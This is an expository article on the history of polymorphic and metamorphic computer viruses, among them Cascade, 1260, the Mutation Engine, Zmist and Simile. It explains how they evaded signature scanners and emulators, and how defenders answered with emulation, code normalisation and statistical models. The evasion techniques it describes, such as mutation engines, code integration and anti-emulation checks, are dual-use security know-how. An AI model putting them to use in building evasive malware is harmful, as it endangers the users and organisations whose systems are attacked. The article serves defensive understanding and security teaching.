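# Polymorphic and Metamorphic Malware and the Limits of Signature-Based Containment

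## How malware signatures work and what they assume

Malware, short for malicious software, is a program covertly planted in a computer or in another program to destroy or steal data or otherwise interfere with the machine's work. The first antivirus programs stopped it by searching files for signatures, which are fixed patterns, such as strings of bytes, found in malware that an analyst has already seen. Malware writers responded with programs whose code changes from copy to copy. Polymorphic malware encrypts an unchanging core differently in each copy, and metamorphic malware rewrites itself entirely. Both exploit the fact that a signature taken from one copy cannot detect another copy that lacks the pattern.

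*Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the classic categories of malware. A virus replicates by inserting copies of itself into other programs or data files, and often needs a user to open the file. A worm is a self-contained program that replicates, usually without anyone's help. A Trojan horse looks harmless but has a hidden malicious purpose, and it does not replicate. Much current malware mixes these types, and the guide advises against spending much time on sorting it. The distinction still matters for signatures in one respect, because a virus or worm can alter its code as it copies itself, whereas a Trojan horse changes only when somebody changes it at the source.

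### Three kinds of signature

The simplest signature is a file hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from the entire contents of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and two different files almost never share one. *File hash signatures*, in the manual for the open-source antivirus program ClamAV, describes hashes as the easiest signatures to make but warns that they work only against static malware, because changing a single byte breaks the match. Paine (2023), in *Indicators of Compromise*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, ranks hashes as both the most precise and the most fragile of the clues defenders share. An attacker can defeat a hash signature just by recompiling the program, which means translating its source code into machine code again.

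A byte string is more forgiving, because it covers only a fragment of the malware and ignores the rest of the file. Take a harmless program that contains the text HELLO WORLD. In the hexadecimal notation that scanners use, a signature for it could be

`48 45 4C 4C 4F ?? 57 4F 52 4C 44`

where each pair of characters is one byte and the question marks are a wildcard that accepts any byte. The pattern matches HELLO WORLD and HELLO-WORLD. It misses "HELLO, WORLD", which has two bytes in the gap, but the format in ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* also allows gaps of variable length, so an analyst could widen the pattern to accept one or two. Konstantinou (2008), in *Metamorphic Virus*, describes a further loosening, developed for IBM's antivirus program, that tolerates a set number of mismatched bytes anywhere in the string. It helped to catch whole families of related viruses,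 and it was slow.

The third kind is a rule that combines several patterns. The standard tool for writing such rules is YARA, in which a rule consists of a set of strings and a logical condition on them. A rule for the toy program might read:

```
rule ToyGreeting
{
    strings:
        $greeting = { 48 45 4C 4C 4F ?? 57 4F 52 4C 44 }
        $signoff  = "see you tomorrow"
    condition:
        $greeting and $signoff and filesize < 200KB
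}
```

Conditions can also count how often a string occurs or specify its position in the file. Neither string here would be good evidence on its own, since many innocent files contain a greeting, but the combination is rarer. Pattern matching is still in use. *YARA-X is stable!* (Alvarez, 2025) announced a rewritten version of the tool for general use, and VirusTotal, which scans files that users submit, runs tens of thousands of rules over billions of files, according to its *yara-x 1.19.0*. But a simple signature on raw content cannot match content that someone has encrypted or sufficiently obfuscated, according to MITRE's *File Content Rules*.

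### From the first sample to a blocked file

A signature starts with a captured copy of the malware. *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection*, by Griffin, Schneider and colleagues, describes the process at Symantec, an antivirus company that then had hundreds of millions of users. Symantec got its samples from customers and competing companies. The wait for a copy causes the first delay, which no engineering at the company can remove. Until a copy reaches an analyst, there is nothing to write a signature from, and the malware runs unhindered.

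*Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, Kephart's patent for IBM, describes how a human expert would then analyze the virus. The expert would turn the machine code into readable form, discard the parts likely to vary between copies, and pick a passage that ordinary programs were unlikely to contain. Kephart proposed to automate this. The system runs an infected program on an isolated machine and lets the virus infect decoy programs. It then lines up the copies, removes every byte that differs, and looks for signatures of roughly 12 to 36 bytes in what remains. It keeps machine instructions and drops data such as messages and constants, because a virus writer can easily change data. Griffin and colleagues made the same choice for the same reason, since many manually written signatures had relied on the malware author's name or the text of a pop-up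 message.

The candidate must then pass a test for false positives, harmless programs wrongly reported as malicious. A false positive can be worse than a miss, since the scanner may block a program that thousands of customers need. Symantec required a false positive rate below 0.1% and regularly tested its signatures against several terabytes of harmless software. Scanning a test collection with the full antivirus engine took several hours, and had to be repeated if a signature failed and was corrected. Griffin and colleagues built an index that could check 100 byte sequences a second against 32 gigabytes of harmless programs, but it required another 52 gigabytes of disk space.

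Distribution used to be the slowest step. According to a 1990s patent, *Method and apparatus for detecting a presence of a computer virus*, a new signature took several months to reach a substantial fraction of customers. By the time of Griffin and colleagues' work, Symantec was sending updates several dozen times a day. Once an update arrives, the scanner on a customer's machine compares files against the new pattern and blocks any that match.

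The speed of that last comparison depends on knowing where to look. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, recounts that early scanners read every program from end to end, which was very slow on the computers of the time. Almost all viruses were shorter than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the file, so a scanner could find most of them by reading less than 8 kilobytes per program. Later scanners followed the program's first instructions and searched where they led. These shortcuts assume that the virus's position is predictable, as well as its bytes.

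Paine recommends removing an indicator once it is no longer useful, because it can still produce false positives. MITRE notes that some vendors have to delete old signatures as their libraries grow.

### How long a pattern has to be

A short pattern turns up by accident. A byte has 256 possible values, so in random data the chance that a particular string of k bytes begins at any given position is 1/256^k. Across N bytes there are about N such positions, and the expected number of accidental matches is

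N / 256^k.

For a terabyte of random data (N = 10^12) this gives:

| Length of pattern | Expected accidental matches |
|---|---|
| 4 bytes | about 230 |
| 6 bytes | about 0.004 |
| 8 bytes | about 0.00000005 |
| 16 bytes | about 3 × 10^-27 |

A scanner searches for many patterns at once, which makes accidental matches more likely. With a million different 8-byte signatures, the expected number of accidental matches rises to about 0.05, while with a million 16-byte signatures it remains negligible. Four-byte patterns are far too short to identify malware but are useful for an initial screening. The security firm Trail of Bits explains that YARA extracts 4-byte pieces from each rule for fast matching. The tool can then reserve the slower full check for files where a piece appears.

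Sixteen bytes would always be enough for a signature if programs were random data, but software is repetitive. Compilers, which translate source code, turn common operations into the same few instruction sequences, and programmers build on shared libraries of ready-made routines. A 16-byte string from a library routine will appear in every program that includes the routine, malicious or not. Konstantinou gives 16 bytes as the usual length for the older 16-bit viruses but adds that 32-bit viruses may need longer strings, especially those written in a high-level language.

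Griffin and colleagues therefore used real software to estimate how common a string was. Their model counts short byte sequences in a large collection of harmless programs and uses the counts to estimate the chance of each byte given the four before it. The product of these chances is the estimate for the whole string. Suppose, for illustration, that each byte had a one-in-two chance given the bytes before it, instead of one in 256. A 16-byte string would then have a probability of 1/2^16 at each position, and a terabyte would contain about 15 million copies. A 48-byte string would still be rare, with an expected 0.004 matches. Griffin and colleagues did choose 48 bytes, but by testing different lengths. Shorter strings covered more malware but raised more false alarms.

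The accuracy of the estimate depends on the collection of programs used to make it. Symantec bought IBM's signature technology in the mid-1990s and found that it produced many false positives. Its engineers believed that the method had worked for IBM because IBM's customers were mainly companies, whose software was fairly easy to collect. Home users ran a much wider range of programs, and no collection could represent them all.

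### The assumption, and the ways to break it

Nachenberg describes a signature as a sequence of instructions that is unique to the virus and present in every infection. The arithmetic above and all the testing on harmless programs concern only uniqueness. The method also assumes that the next copy will share the pattern with the sample already seen. Early file-infecting viruses satisfied this assumption because they spread identical copies of themselves. Kephart's decoys provide some evidence for it, but according to the patent, the copies an analyst produces may not show all the variation a virus is capable of.

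A longer pattern causes fewer false alarms, but a change in the malware is more likely to break it. If each byte had an independent 1% chance of changing in the next copy, a 16-byte pattern would survive intact 85% of the time and a 48-byte pattern 62% of the time. A hash of a whole file of ordinary size would almost never match the next copy. The tradeoff still holds for real malware, although its changes are not independent in this way and a virus that rewrites itself may alter everything at once.

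Malware writers have found several ways to break it:

- Encrypted malware scrambles its main body with a key that usually changes from copy to copy, while the decryptor, the short routine that restores the body before it runs, stays the same.
- Oligomorphic malware has a limited number of alternative decryptors, a few dozen in the virus Whale and 96 in Win95/Memorial by Konstantinou's account.
- Polymorphic malware uses a mutation engine, a component that produces a new decryptor for every copy, while the encrypted body stays the same underneath.
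- Metamorphic malware rewrites its whole body at each copy, so that no constant code appears even in memory.
- Server-side polymorphic malware comes in new variants from the attacker's own server, so that the mutation engine never reaches the victim.

Shifting each letter of the toy program's HELLO WORLD forward by one place in the alphabet encrypts it as IFMMP XPSME, and shifting by two gives JGNNQ YQTNF. The old signature matches neither. But each copy must also carry a readable instruction to shift the letters back, and only the number in that instruction changes. Nachenberg reports that analysts could usually detect encrypted viruses by their decryptors, most of which contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, though such short signatures raised the risk of false identification. Polymorphic malware varies the decryptor too, but its body must still decrypt itself to run. A scanner can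 exploit this through emulation, which means running the suspect program inside a simulated computer.

### Detection and containment

Detecting malware means establishing that a particular program is malicious. Souppaya and Scarfone divide containment into stopping the spread of malware and preventing further damage to machines already hit. A signature can serve both detection and containment if the scanner blocks the files it matches. But a scanner may only log the event or raise an alert, which Paine lists among the common reactions to a match, and neither stops the malware by itself. A match also doesn't protect the next machine if a worm has already spread to it.

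Malware can be contained without a signature. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that controls based largely on signatures cannot keep up when attackers can send a unique program to each victim. They advise organisations to be ready to shut down the services that malware uses, suspend internet access or physically disconnect machines. These measures do not depend on recognising the malware's code, so changing the code does not evade them.

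Other, narrower measures rely on an invariant outside the code. An invariant is anything that stays the same across all variants and that defenders can use to recognise or block them. Paine gives the example of an attacker who recompiles a program so that it no longer matches its known hash. If the new version still contacts a known internet domain for instructions, blocking that domain cuts it off. If an attacker changes tools between campaigns but always breaks in through the same software flaw, fixing the flaw keeps all of those tools out. Behavioural detection looks for invariants in what a program does while it runs.

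An organisation that disconnects its network to stop a worm also stops its own work, and Souppaya and Scarfone call the decision to reconnect difficult. They advise keeping the restrictions until so few machines are infected or vulnerable that a new outbreak would matter little. They leave the final decision to management because the business bears the consequences.

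## Polymorphic viruses of the 1990s and the emulators that caught them

Cascade, a DOS virus that Pearce's *Viral Polymorphism* (2003) says was discovered in Germany in 1988, encrypted all of its code except a short decryptor. It used XOR, an operation that compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. A second XOR with the same key restores the original byte. Cascade applied XOR twice to every byte, using two keys that changed from one byte to the next, and Konstantinou notes that one key depended on the length of the infected program. The encrypted body therefore looked different in programs of different lengths, but antivirus programs could still detect Cascade by its decryptor, which stayed the same.

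However, a match on a decryptor was weak evidence. Konstantinou points out that when several viruses shared one decryptor, the scanner could not identify the virus or determine how to repair the file. Some harmless programs that protect themselves against debugging tools also contain similar routines. Antivirus developers therefore added a second check, which Nachenberg calls X-raying, that attacks the encryption directly.

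Suppose a file contains the bytes `D1 DC D5 D5 D6`, and the scanner is searching for an encrypted copy of HELLO, which is `48 45 4C 4C 4F` in hexadecimal. If the first byte stands for 48, the key must be D1 XOR 48, which is 99. XORing the other four bytes with 99 gives `45 4C 4C 4F`, which confirms the key. This method, called X-ray scanning, works because the scanner has the unencrypted virus body to compare against and the encryption is weak, as Nachenberg reported it was in a high percentage of encrypted viruses. It doesn't use the decryptor, so it works even when a virus writer has buried the decryptor deep in the host program. It is slow when the body's starting position is unknown, because the scanner must repeat the test at many positions.

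### Decryptors that vary

*The Shape Shifters*, a 1993 tutorial in the trade journal Virus Bulletin, observes that two instructions in Cascade's decryptor could have swapped places without affecting the result. The swap would have broken any search string that covered them. Mark Washburn, who described himself as a virus researcher, built this kind of change into a virus called 1260. According to *First Report on 1260, aka V2P1*, the virus came to notice in January 1990 and was largely based on an older one, Vienna. Every copy's decryptor had the same eight essential instructions, but their order varied, and random instructions with no useful effect separated them. Konstantinou reports that the longest run of bytes common to all copies was three bytes long. By the formula N / 256^k, a three-byte pattern would turn up by chance about 60,000 times in a terabyte of random data.

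The two copies of a toy decryptor below show the main ways to vary its code. Both undo the one-letter shift that turned HELLO into IFMMP. A register is a small named storage slot inside the processor.

| Step | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put 5 in register A | Put the position of the first letter in register D |
| 2 | Put the position of the first letter in register B | Add 7 to register F |
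| 3 | Shift the letter at position B back by one | Put 5 in register C |
| 4 | Add 1 to B | Shift the letter at position D back by one |
| 5 | Subtract 1 from A | Subtract 1 from C |
| 6 | If A is not 0, return to step 3 | Add 2 to D, then subtract 1 |
| 7 | | If C is not 0, return to step 4 |

The two copies have no line in common. The second uses different registers, sets them up in a different order, and replaces "add 1" with an equivalent pair of operations. It also contains a junk instruction, since nothing uses register F.

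These choices multiply. Take a decryptor of eight instructions, five of which can go in any order. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. If the decryptor needs three registers and can choose them from six, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways to assign them. If each of the eight instructions has three equivalent forms, there are 3^8 = 6,561 combinations. The total is

120 × 120 × 6,561 = 94,478,400,

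or about 94 million forms.

The multiplication assumes that the choices are independent, which they rarely are in real code. Yetiser (1992), in *Mutation Engine Report*, notes that only four registers of the Intel processors of the time could serve as an index to step through data. If one of the three registers must come from a particular four, the 120 assignments fall to 80. If one of the five movable instructions must come before another, the 120 orders fall to 60. Together, these constraints leave about 31 million forms. But allowing one of five junk instructions, or none, before each of the eight real ones increases the original 94 million forms to about 160 trillion.

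A scanner could not store a signature for every form. At 16 bytes each, signatures for 94 million decryptors would fill 1.5 gigabytes, and the larger of Yetiser's two test machines had a 100-megabyte hard disk. But a scanner can look for what the forms have in common. Jim Bates, who wrote an antivirus program called VIS, told Virus Bulletin that a polymorphic decryptor must be unencrypted and must contain some kind of loop. Other regularities come from the program that generates the decryptors. In the same issue, Edward Beroset analyzed one such generator, the Nuke Encryption Device, and found that the loops it produced always counted down to zero and closed with the same type of jump instruction.

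Antivirus companies used such regularities to write a separate detection routine for each virus, with uneven results. In June 1992 Virus Bulletin tested 17 packages on 150 files infected with six polymorphic viruses. Fifteen packages detected all 20 copies of 1260, then more than two years old, and the other two detected nothing. Only eight detected all 150 infected files, and two detected 1260 but none of the other five viruses.

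### The Mutation Engine

Washburn's decryptors were part of his own viruses, but a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger made polymorphism available to others with the Mutation Engine (MtE). Konstantinou dates its release to 1991 and Pearce to 1992. The engine was a module of about 2 kilobytes that a virus writer could link into a virus, and it came with documentation and a demonstration virus called Dedicated. The writer had to know how to program a virus in assembly language, but not how the engine worked. By September 1992 at least four viruses used it, according to Virus Bulletin (1992).

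Each time a virus with the engine infects a file, the engine generates a new decryptor and a matching encryption routine. The virus encrypts copies of its body and the engine, then attaches both to the file with the new decryptor in front. Yetiser found that the decryptors varied in length and began with long sequences of redundant instructions. No simple search string could match them all, even with wildcards.

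Vesselin Bontchev of the University of Hamburg generated thousands of samples and ran scanners on them. He posted these results in VIRUS-L Digest (1992), a moderated mailing list:

| Scanner | Missed, of about 9,469 | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| FindVirus 4.15 | 744 | 7.9% |
| Virex 2.3 | 664 | 7.0% |
| F-Prot 2.03a | 13 | 0.14% |
| SCAN 89-B | 4 | 0.04% |
| FindVirus 4.19 | 1 | 0.01% |
| UTScan 23.00.12 | 0 | 0% |
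| Digital Dispatch's detector | 0 | 0% |

A sales bulletin issued in the name of McAfee Associates, the maker of SCAN, presented the scanner's four misses as 99.95% effectiveness. McAfee told Bontchev that the bulletin was not the company's own. Bontchev replied that SCAN had failed, as had every scanner that missed even one sample, because a scanner detects a virus only if it detects all its forms. According to the September editorial in Virus Bulletin, a single miss matters because the missed file can eventually reinfect every suitable program on the machine. Other practitioners thought 99% detection or less was good enough, since an owner who saw a few infected files detected would know to delete every program and restore clean copies.

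The two sides were talking about different tasks, detecting an outbreak and removing it. Suppose a machine has 20 infected files and the scanner's misses are independent. FindVirus 4.15 would almost certainly find at least one of them. It would find all 20 only about 19% of the time, so an owner who deleted just the flagged files would usually leave the virus in place. On a machine with 100 infected files, even SCAN, with its four misses, would leave at least one about 4% of the time. Partial detection could therefore contain the virus only if the owner then replaced every program.

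Yetiser's tests help explain why scanners kept missing a few samples. About 91% of the engine's decryptors were one type, and two rarer types made up 2% and 1.5%. In the remaining 5.5% of cases, the decryptor did nothing and the virus body was unencrypted. Among 1,000 samples of a virus called Pogue, F-PROT 2.04 missed three, all from the 1.5% type. F-PROT and another scanner also misidentified about 6% of the samples as other viruses, apparently because they did not account for the unencrypted ones. F-PROT's "quick scan" setting missed every sample of both viruses Yetiser tested.

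Fridrik Skulason, who wrote F-PROT and was Virus Bulletin's technical editor, later ran the scanner overnight on slightly more than a million samples, and it missed none. By the usual statistical rule, this makes a true miss rate above about three in a million unlikely. But if the engine could produce a billion equally likely forms, some 3,000 of them could still escape. Bontchev accepted that tests could only prove a scanner unreliable. Stolz (1992), in *Re: SCAN 95b doesn't find MtE in EXE files*, argued that reliability could still be proved. An analyst would reconstruct the engine's algorithm from a sample, derive the set of all decryptors it could produce, and then design a detector and prove that it covered the set. Stolz thought deriving the set would be the hardest step.

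A widely shared engine had a drawback for virus writers, because defenders could study it too. Once a scanner recognised the engine's decryptors, it could recognise new viruses that used them. Virus Bulletin expected scanners that could already detect the engine to have no trouble with Cryptlab, a new virus built on it. Alan Solomon, who wrote FindVirus, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) that the engine was "not a threat", although polymorphic viruses in general were "a major pain". But other writers soon released more engines. Nachenberg's white paper for Symantec, *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, reported that researchers had identified 50 by mid-1996. Different engines could produce similar decryptors, so a decryptor was poor evidence of which virus it decrypted. Writing a detection routine by hand for a single virus could take days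 or months.

### Running the virus to expose its body

All this effort went into the part of the virus that changed. Solomon's company had by late 1993 added a "Generic Decryption Engine" to its product, and several other companies adopted the approach over the next few years. Generic decryption lets the decryptor do its work and then searches for the body. It takes five steps:

1. The scanner loads the suspect file into an emulator, where nothing that runs can touch the real machine.
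2. The emulator carries out the program's instructions one at a time, beginning with the first one that would run on a real computer. In an infected file, this usually leads straight to the decryptor.
3. The emulator keeps a record of every area of simulated memory that the program changes.
4. At intervals, the scanner searches the changed areas for ordinary signatures taken from virus bodies.
5. If a signature matches, the scanner reports the virus by name. Otherwise a control module decides whether to continue or to declare the file clean.

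This method would catch either of the toy decryptors. Each pass through the loop changes one letter in the simulated memory, from IFMMP to HFMMP, then HEMMP, and so on. After five passes the memory contains HELLO, which matches the original signature. The scanner can find this match without identifying which of the 94 million decryptors ran or what kind of encryption it used.

Emulation worked because polymorphic viruses changed only their appearance, so a signature from the decrypted body matched every copy. The signature was also long and specific enough to identify the exact virus, which reduced false positives and let the scanner determine how to repair the file. Nachenberg reports that researchers could now add detection of a new polymorphic virus to a scanner within minutes or hours, while a virus writer might spend weeks or months on an elaborate engine.

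Neither Nachenberg's article nor the Symantec paper gives a measured detection rate for the method. Polymorphic viruses were still in circulation in mid-1996, when Symantec counted 20, up from 16 a year earlier. Two of them, One Half and Natas, were among the 20 most common viruses of any kind in a survey that year.

### When to stop

Most files are clean and never produce a match that would end the emulation, so the emulator needs another way to decide when to stop. Nachenberg estimates that emulating each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but scanning a computer with 5,000 programs would then take 17 days. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast, but it would miss a virus whose decryptor begins with a long run of junk instructions. Nachenberg compares deciding when to stop to the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve for every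 other program: determining whether it will finish. In 1997 antivirus researchers had not agreed on a solution, and each product used its own.

One approach scored the program's behaviour as it ran. In Symantec's illustration, every file starts with a 10% probability of infection, and the emulator continues for as long as the probability is above zero. An instruction that does nothing adds 0.5 points, and overwriting a register before anything has used its contents adds 1.2. The probability falls by 5 points if the program goes 100 instructions without writing to memory, and by 15 if it calls the operating system. Emulation of an ordinary program that calls DOS early therefore ends almost at once. A decryptor with ten do-nothing instructions in its first hundred gains 5 points, which offsets the penalty for not writing to memory, so the junk instructions that hide it from a signature also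 keep the emulator running longer.

Rules of this kind were hard to maintain. In Symantec's example, changing a set of rules tuned to 500 viruses to catch five new ones might cause it to miss ten of the original 500. To avoid this problem, Symantec's Striker system kept a separate profile of the behaviour of each known polymorphic virus and engine, so adding a profile did not affect the others. As a program ran, Striker ruled out every profile that the program's behaviour contradicted, and it stopped when none was left. The white paper promotes Striker but gives no figures for its speed or accuracy. A profile could also describe only a virus or engine that researchers had already studied.

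### Code that behaves differently in an emulator

Generic decryption assumes that a virus will decrypt itself in the emulator as it would on a real computer. Nachenberg gives the example of a decryptor written for the older 80286 processor, which an emulator of the newer 80486 might not run correctly. Emulating every file on about 20 types of processor would make the scanner too slow to use. Such a virus could infect fewer computers, though, since it could not run on a real 80486 either.

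The Symantec paper also says that a virus might decrypt itself only half the time, so that a scanner would often detect nothing. Or it might sit in a program that waits for the user to press a certain key, which never happens in an emulator. Konstantinou, writing a decade later, adds that some malware checks for signs of an emulator and doesn't run if it finds them. Even without such a check, long decryption loops are a problem because emulating them can take several minutes.

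Nachenberg's remedy for these viruses was to return to hand-written detection routines, which was practical only while such viruses were few. Yetiser had already argued in 1992 that scanners should not be the first line of defence. He preferred integrity checkers, which record a checksum of each program and raise an alert when the program changes. A virus that infects program files usually has to modify them, whatever its own code looks like. But legitimate software updates also modify program files, and Pearce warns that a virus can wait for an update and make its own changes at the same time.

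Even a perfect emulator would expose only what the virus decrypts, and a metamorphic virus has no constant body to expose.

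## Metamorphic viruses: Zmist and Simile

Some early metamorphic viruses for Windows changed so little that ordinary signatures could still catch them. Regswap, which a virus writer known as Vecna created in December 1998, kept the same instructions in every copy and changed only the registers, so a pattern with wildcards in place of the registers could match it. Ghost, discovered in May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines, which are self-contained blocks of code. Ten blocks can go in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, but a search string taken from inside one block matches in all of them. The Symantec researchers Ször and Ferrie describe both viruses in *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a paper first presented in 2001, and add that beyond a certain level of change, no reasonable number of strings is enough to detect a virus.

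### Zmist: a virus mixed into its host

A Russian virus writer known as Zombie released Zmist in January 2001. Zmist takes the host program apart and spreads its own instructions among the host's, whereas most earlier file-infecting viruses added their code in one piece. In *Zmist Opportunities*, Ferrie and Ször (2001) call this technique code integration and say they had not seen it in any earlier virus.

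Inserting code into a program is difficult because programs are full of references from one place to another. Suppose line 2 of a program reads "go to line 5". If someone inserts three new lines after line 2, the instruction must become "go to line 8", or the program will break. In machine code, the corrected instruction may also take up more bytes than the old one, which shifts the code after it and requires further corrections. Zmist repeats the process until every reference is right, then replaces the original file with the rebuilt one. Ferrie and Ször saw no crashes in their tests.

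The engine needed 32 megabytes of memory and a table in the host file that listed which numbers were addresses. It skipped files of 448 kilobytes or larger and programs whose code it could not distinguish from their data.

Zmist also rewrites its own body once on each machine it infects, swapping instructions for equivalent ones and adding junk code. In the first version, 80% of the files it processed received an encrypted body and a polymorphic decryptor, scattered through the host in pieces linked by jumps. Another 10% received an unencrypted body, and the remaining 10% received many useless jumps but no virus.

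An infected program still starts with its own first instruction, and in some copies no jump or call leads to the virus. Instead, the program runs into the virus's code partway through. Scanners that looked at the start and end of a file, or that followed its first few instructions, could therefore miss the virus. However, the virus never ran if its code landed in a part of the program that nobody used.

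### Simile: a cycle of rewriting

Simile appeared in March 2002 in the magazine of the virus-writing group 29A. Perriot, Ferrie and Ször (2002), in *Striking Similarities*, put Simile's source code at about 14,000 lines, about 90% of which belonged to the engine that rewrites the virus. The engine produces each new body in five steps. The right-hand column of the table shows these steps applied to a harmless program that prints the number 10.

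| Step | What the engine does | Toy program after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Disassemble | Translates the machine code into an intermediate form that does not depend on the processor | `a = 2; x = a * 3; c = 9; y = 4; print x + y` |
| Simplify | Removes redundant and unused instructions that earlier generations added | `x = 6; y = 4; print x + y` |
| Reorder | Changes the order of the parts | `y = 4; x = 6; print x + y` |
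| Expand | Adds new redundant and unused instructions | `b = 1; y = b + 3; x = 10 - 4; d = 8; print x + y` |
| Reassemble | Translates the result back into machine code | The same program in machine code |

The first and last versions both set x to 6 and y to 4 before printing the sum, but only the print instruction is the same in both.

If Simile didn't simplify its code before expanding it, each generation would add junk to the junk it had inherited. The first generation was about 32 kilobytes long. If every rewriting doubled the length, the tenth generation after it would take up 32 megabytes and the twentieth 32 gigabytes. Because the engine simplifies first, it always expands a program of roughly the original size. Perriot and colleagues note that most early metamorphic viruses could only expand.

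The intermediate form also made it possible to produce code for other systems. Virus Bulletin's *As complex as Euler's formula* (2002) reported that by June 2002 a version of Simile could infect Linux programs as well as Windows ones.

### Why emulation and a signature scan no longer suffice

A polymorphic virus at some point decrypts its whole body in memory, where a scanner can match a signature against it. Ször and Ferrie point out that this never happens with a complex metamorphic virus, even if it also uses encryption. An emulator that ran Zmist's decryptor would obtain a body that Zmist had rewritten on the last machine it infected, so a signature taken from another machine's copy might not match.

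Simile also made emulation unreliable. In some copies, the decryptor randomly either decrypts the virus body or quits, so emulating the file may not expose the body to a scanner.

Emulation can still reveal what the code computes. Both versions of the toy program hold a 6 and a 4 when they reach the print instruction, however they computed those numbers. Ször and Ferrie use this approach on ACG, a metamorphic virus from the DOS era. In one class of ACG viruses, two registers always contain the same values when the virus makes a certain call to the operating system. A scanner can stop the emulator at such calls, check the values and detect the virus once enough of them match. An analyst must first study the virus to find the right calls, and Ször and Ferrie report that most antivirus products still missed ACG from time to time.

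### Detection routines for a single virus

Antivirus companies went back to writing a separate routine for each difficult virus. The quickest check was of the file's structure. When Zmist infects a file with an encrypted copy, it reserves at least 32 kilobytes of extra memory for the program's data without lengthening the file's data section. A scanner can look for this mismatch, but legitimate compressed programs have it too. Zmist also marked infected files with the letter Z to avoid infecting them twice, but its author, Zombie, removed the mark in the second version.

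A more reliable routine disassembles the program, skips the junk and checks whether the meaningful instructions occur in the expected order. This was enough to detect Puron, a virus that always ran the same instructions in the same order with junk and jumps between them. The routine took time, however, and Ször and Ferrie warned that detecting a single virus, even one that existed only in researchers' collections, could slow scanning by 5–15%.

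Martinsen (2008), in *Detection of Junk Instructions in Computer Viruses*, a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, describes how hard it was to find a way to detect Zmist. The problem came from Norman, a Norwegian antivirus company that could not detect the virus at the time. Martinsen spent about eight months on it, mostly comparing decryptors by hand. All of them saved the contents of each register before overwriting it, because the host program would need those contents again. They also contained no subroutine calls, and no conditional jumps except the one that closed the decryption loop. Each of these properties can occur in harmless code, but Martinsen expected the combination to be rare.

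The routine found 167 of 178 decryptors, or 94%. It missed the other 11 because the disassembler never reached them, usually after failing to determine a jump's target. When Martinsen supplied the starting addresses by hand, the routine recognised all 11. In one of these files, the virus was in a function the program never used, so that copy was probably harmless. The test used only infected files, so it did not measure the false-positive rate.

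### Reducing variants to a common form

A routine for Zmist is useless against Simile. A more general approach is to undo the rewriting and then apply an ordinary signature, which is often called code normalisation. In 2003 Perriot, in *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization*, proposed using the techniques by which compilers make programs faster. Take this version of the toy program:

```
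a = 2
b = a
x = b * 3
c = 9
print x
```

Copy propagation replaces a copied value with its original, so the third line becomes `x = a * 3`. Constant folding does arithmetic in advance, and since `a` is 2, the line becomes `x = 6`. Nothing now uses `a`, `b` or `c`, so dead-code elimination deletes the lines that set them. Only `x = 6` and `print x` remain, and many other disguised versions would reduce to the same two lines.

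Perriot built a prototype and ran it on fragments of real viruses. Symantec's *Countering polymorphic malicious computer code through code optimization*, a patent filed in 2004, gives the results:

- In Zperm, a virus that cuts its code into pieces linked by jumps, removing the jumps put the pieces back in order, and a simple search string could then detect the virus.
- In Zmist, constant folding recovered a series of numbers that spell out "with morning comes Mistfall", the title of a science fiction story after which Zombie had named the engine.
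- In Simile's decryptor, the prototype recovered the name of a Windows function that the code had assembled from disguised numbers.
- In Dislex, a polymorphic virus, it cut a decryption loop from more than thirty instructions to six, which would make emulation about five times faster.

These examples show that the method can expose an invariant, but not how often it would succeed on whole files, and the patent gives no detection rate. For Zmist, someone had to specify where the virus began before the prototype could process it. Some simplifications are also safe only under conditions that are undecidable, meaning that no program can check them in every case. According to the patent, the simplified version need not behave exactly like the original, because a scanner only has to recognise it.

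The amount of code the optimiser deletes can itself be a warning sign. According to the patent, dead code typically makes up more than 25% of what polymorphic engines produce and almost none of an ordinary program. Martinsen's measurements support the contrast but suggest it would be hard to use on whole files. Junk made up about 3% of the instructions in files infected with Zmist, where the host's code diluted it, and 0.06% of those in 39,638 clean files. But 53 of the clean files appeared to contain more than 5% junk, partly because the disassembler had misread some instructions.

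Commercial scanners of the time failed even on easier cases. Christodorescu and Jha (2003), in *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, found that very simple changes to known viruses defeated all three products they tested. Their own prototype, which analysed what the code did instead of matching its bytes, still detected the viruses after common changes.

### Statistical models of instruction sequences

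Normalisation tries to recover one common program from a virus's variants. Wong (2006), in *Analysis and Detection of Metamorphic Computer Viruses*, a master's project supervised by Mark Stamp at San Jose State University, instead asked whether the variants shared statistical patterns. Wong modelled each family of viruses with a hidden Markov model, a tool from speech recognition. At each step, the model moves between internal states with a certain probability and produces a symbol, here the name of an instruction such as "move" or "add". Training adjusts the probabilities until the model assigns high probability to the instruction sequences found in known members of the family. A scanner can then score a new program by the probability the model assigns to its instructions.

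Suppose, for example, that "add" follows "move" 60% of the time in a virus family but only 20% of the time in ordinary software. If a program contains ten moves, each followed by an add, that pattern is 3^10, or about 59,000, times more probable under the model of the family than under the model of ordinary software. Many instruction pairs together can therefore provide strong evidence, even though no single pair is a signature.

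The hidden Markov models detected all the metamorphic viruses in the test set with very high accuracy, while popular commercial scanners missed the most heavily altered ones. In *Detecting Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses*, Venkatachalam and Stamp then tried the method on viruses for which reliable static detection is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. These viruses evaded commercial scanners, but a hidden Markov model detected them easily. A proof that perfect detection is hard therefore doesn't rule out a method that is allowed some errors.

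Wong's variants came from virus construction kits, programs that generate viruses for people who cannot write their own, and not from Zmist or Simile. Martinsen had tried a cruder statistical method on Zmist, counting how often each instruction occurred, but abandoned it. The decryptor made up 59% of the instructions in one infected file but only 0.8% in another, too little to affect the totals. In a third file, the decryptor's mix of instructions resembled that of clean code. A model of instruction sequences uses more information than a count, but the decryptor's instructions would be diluted in the same way if the model scored a whole file.

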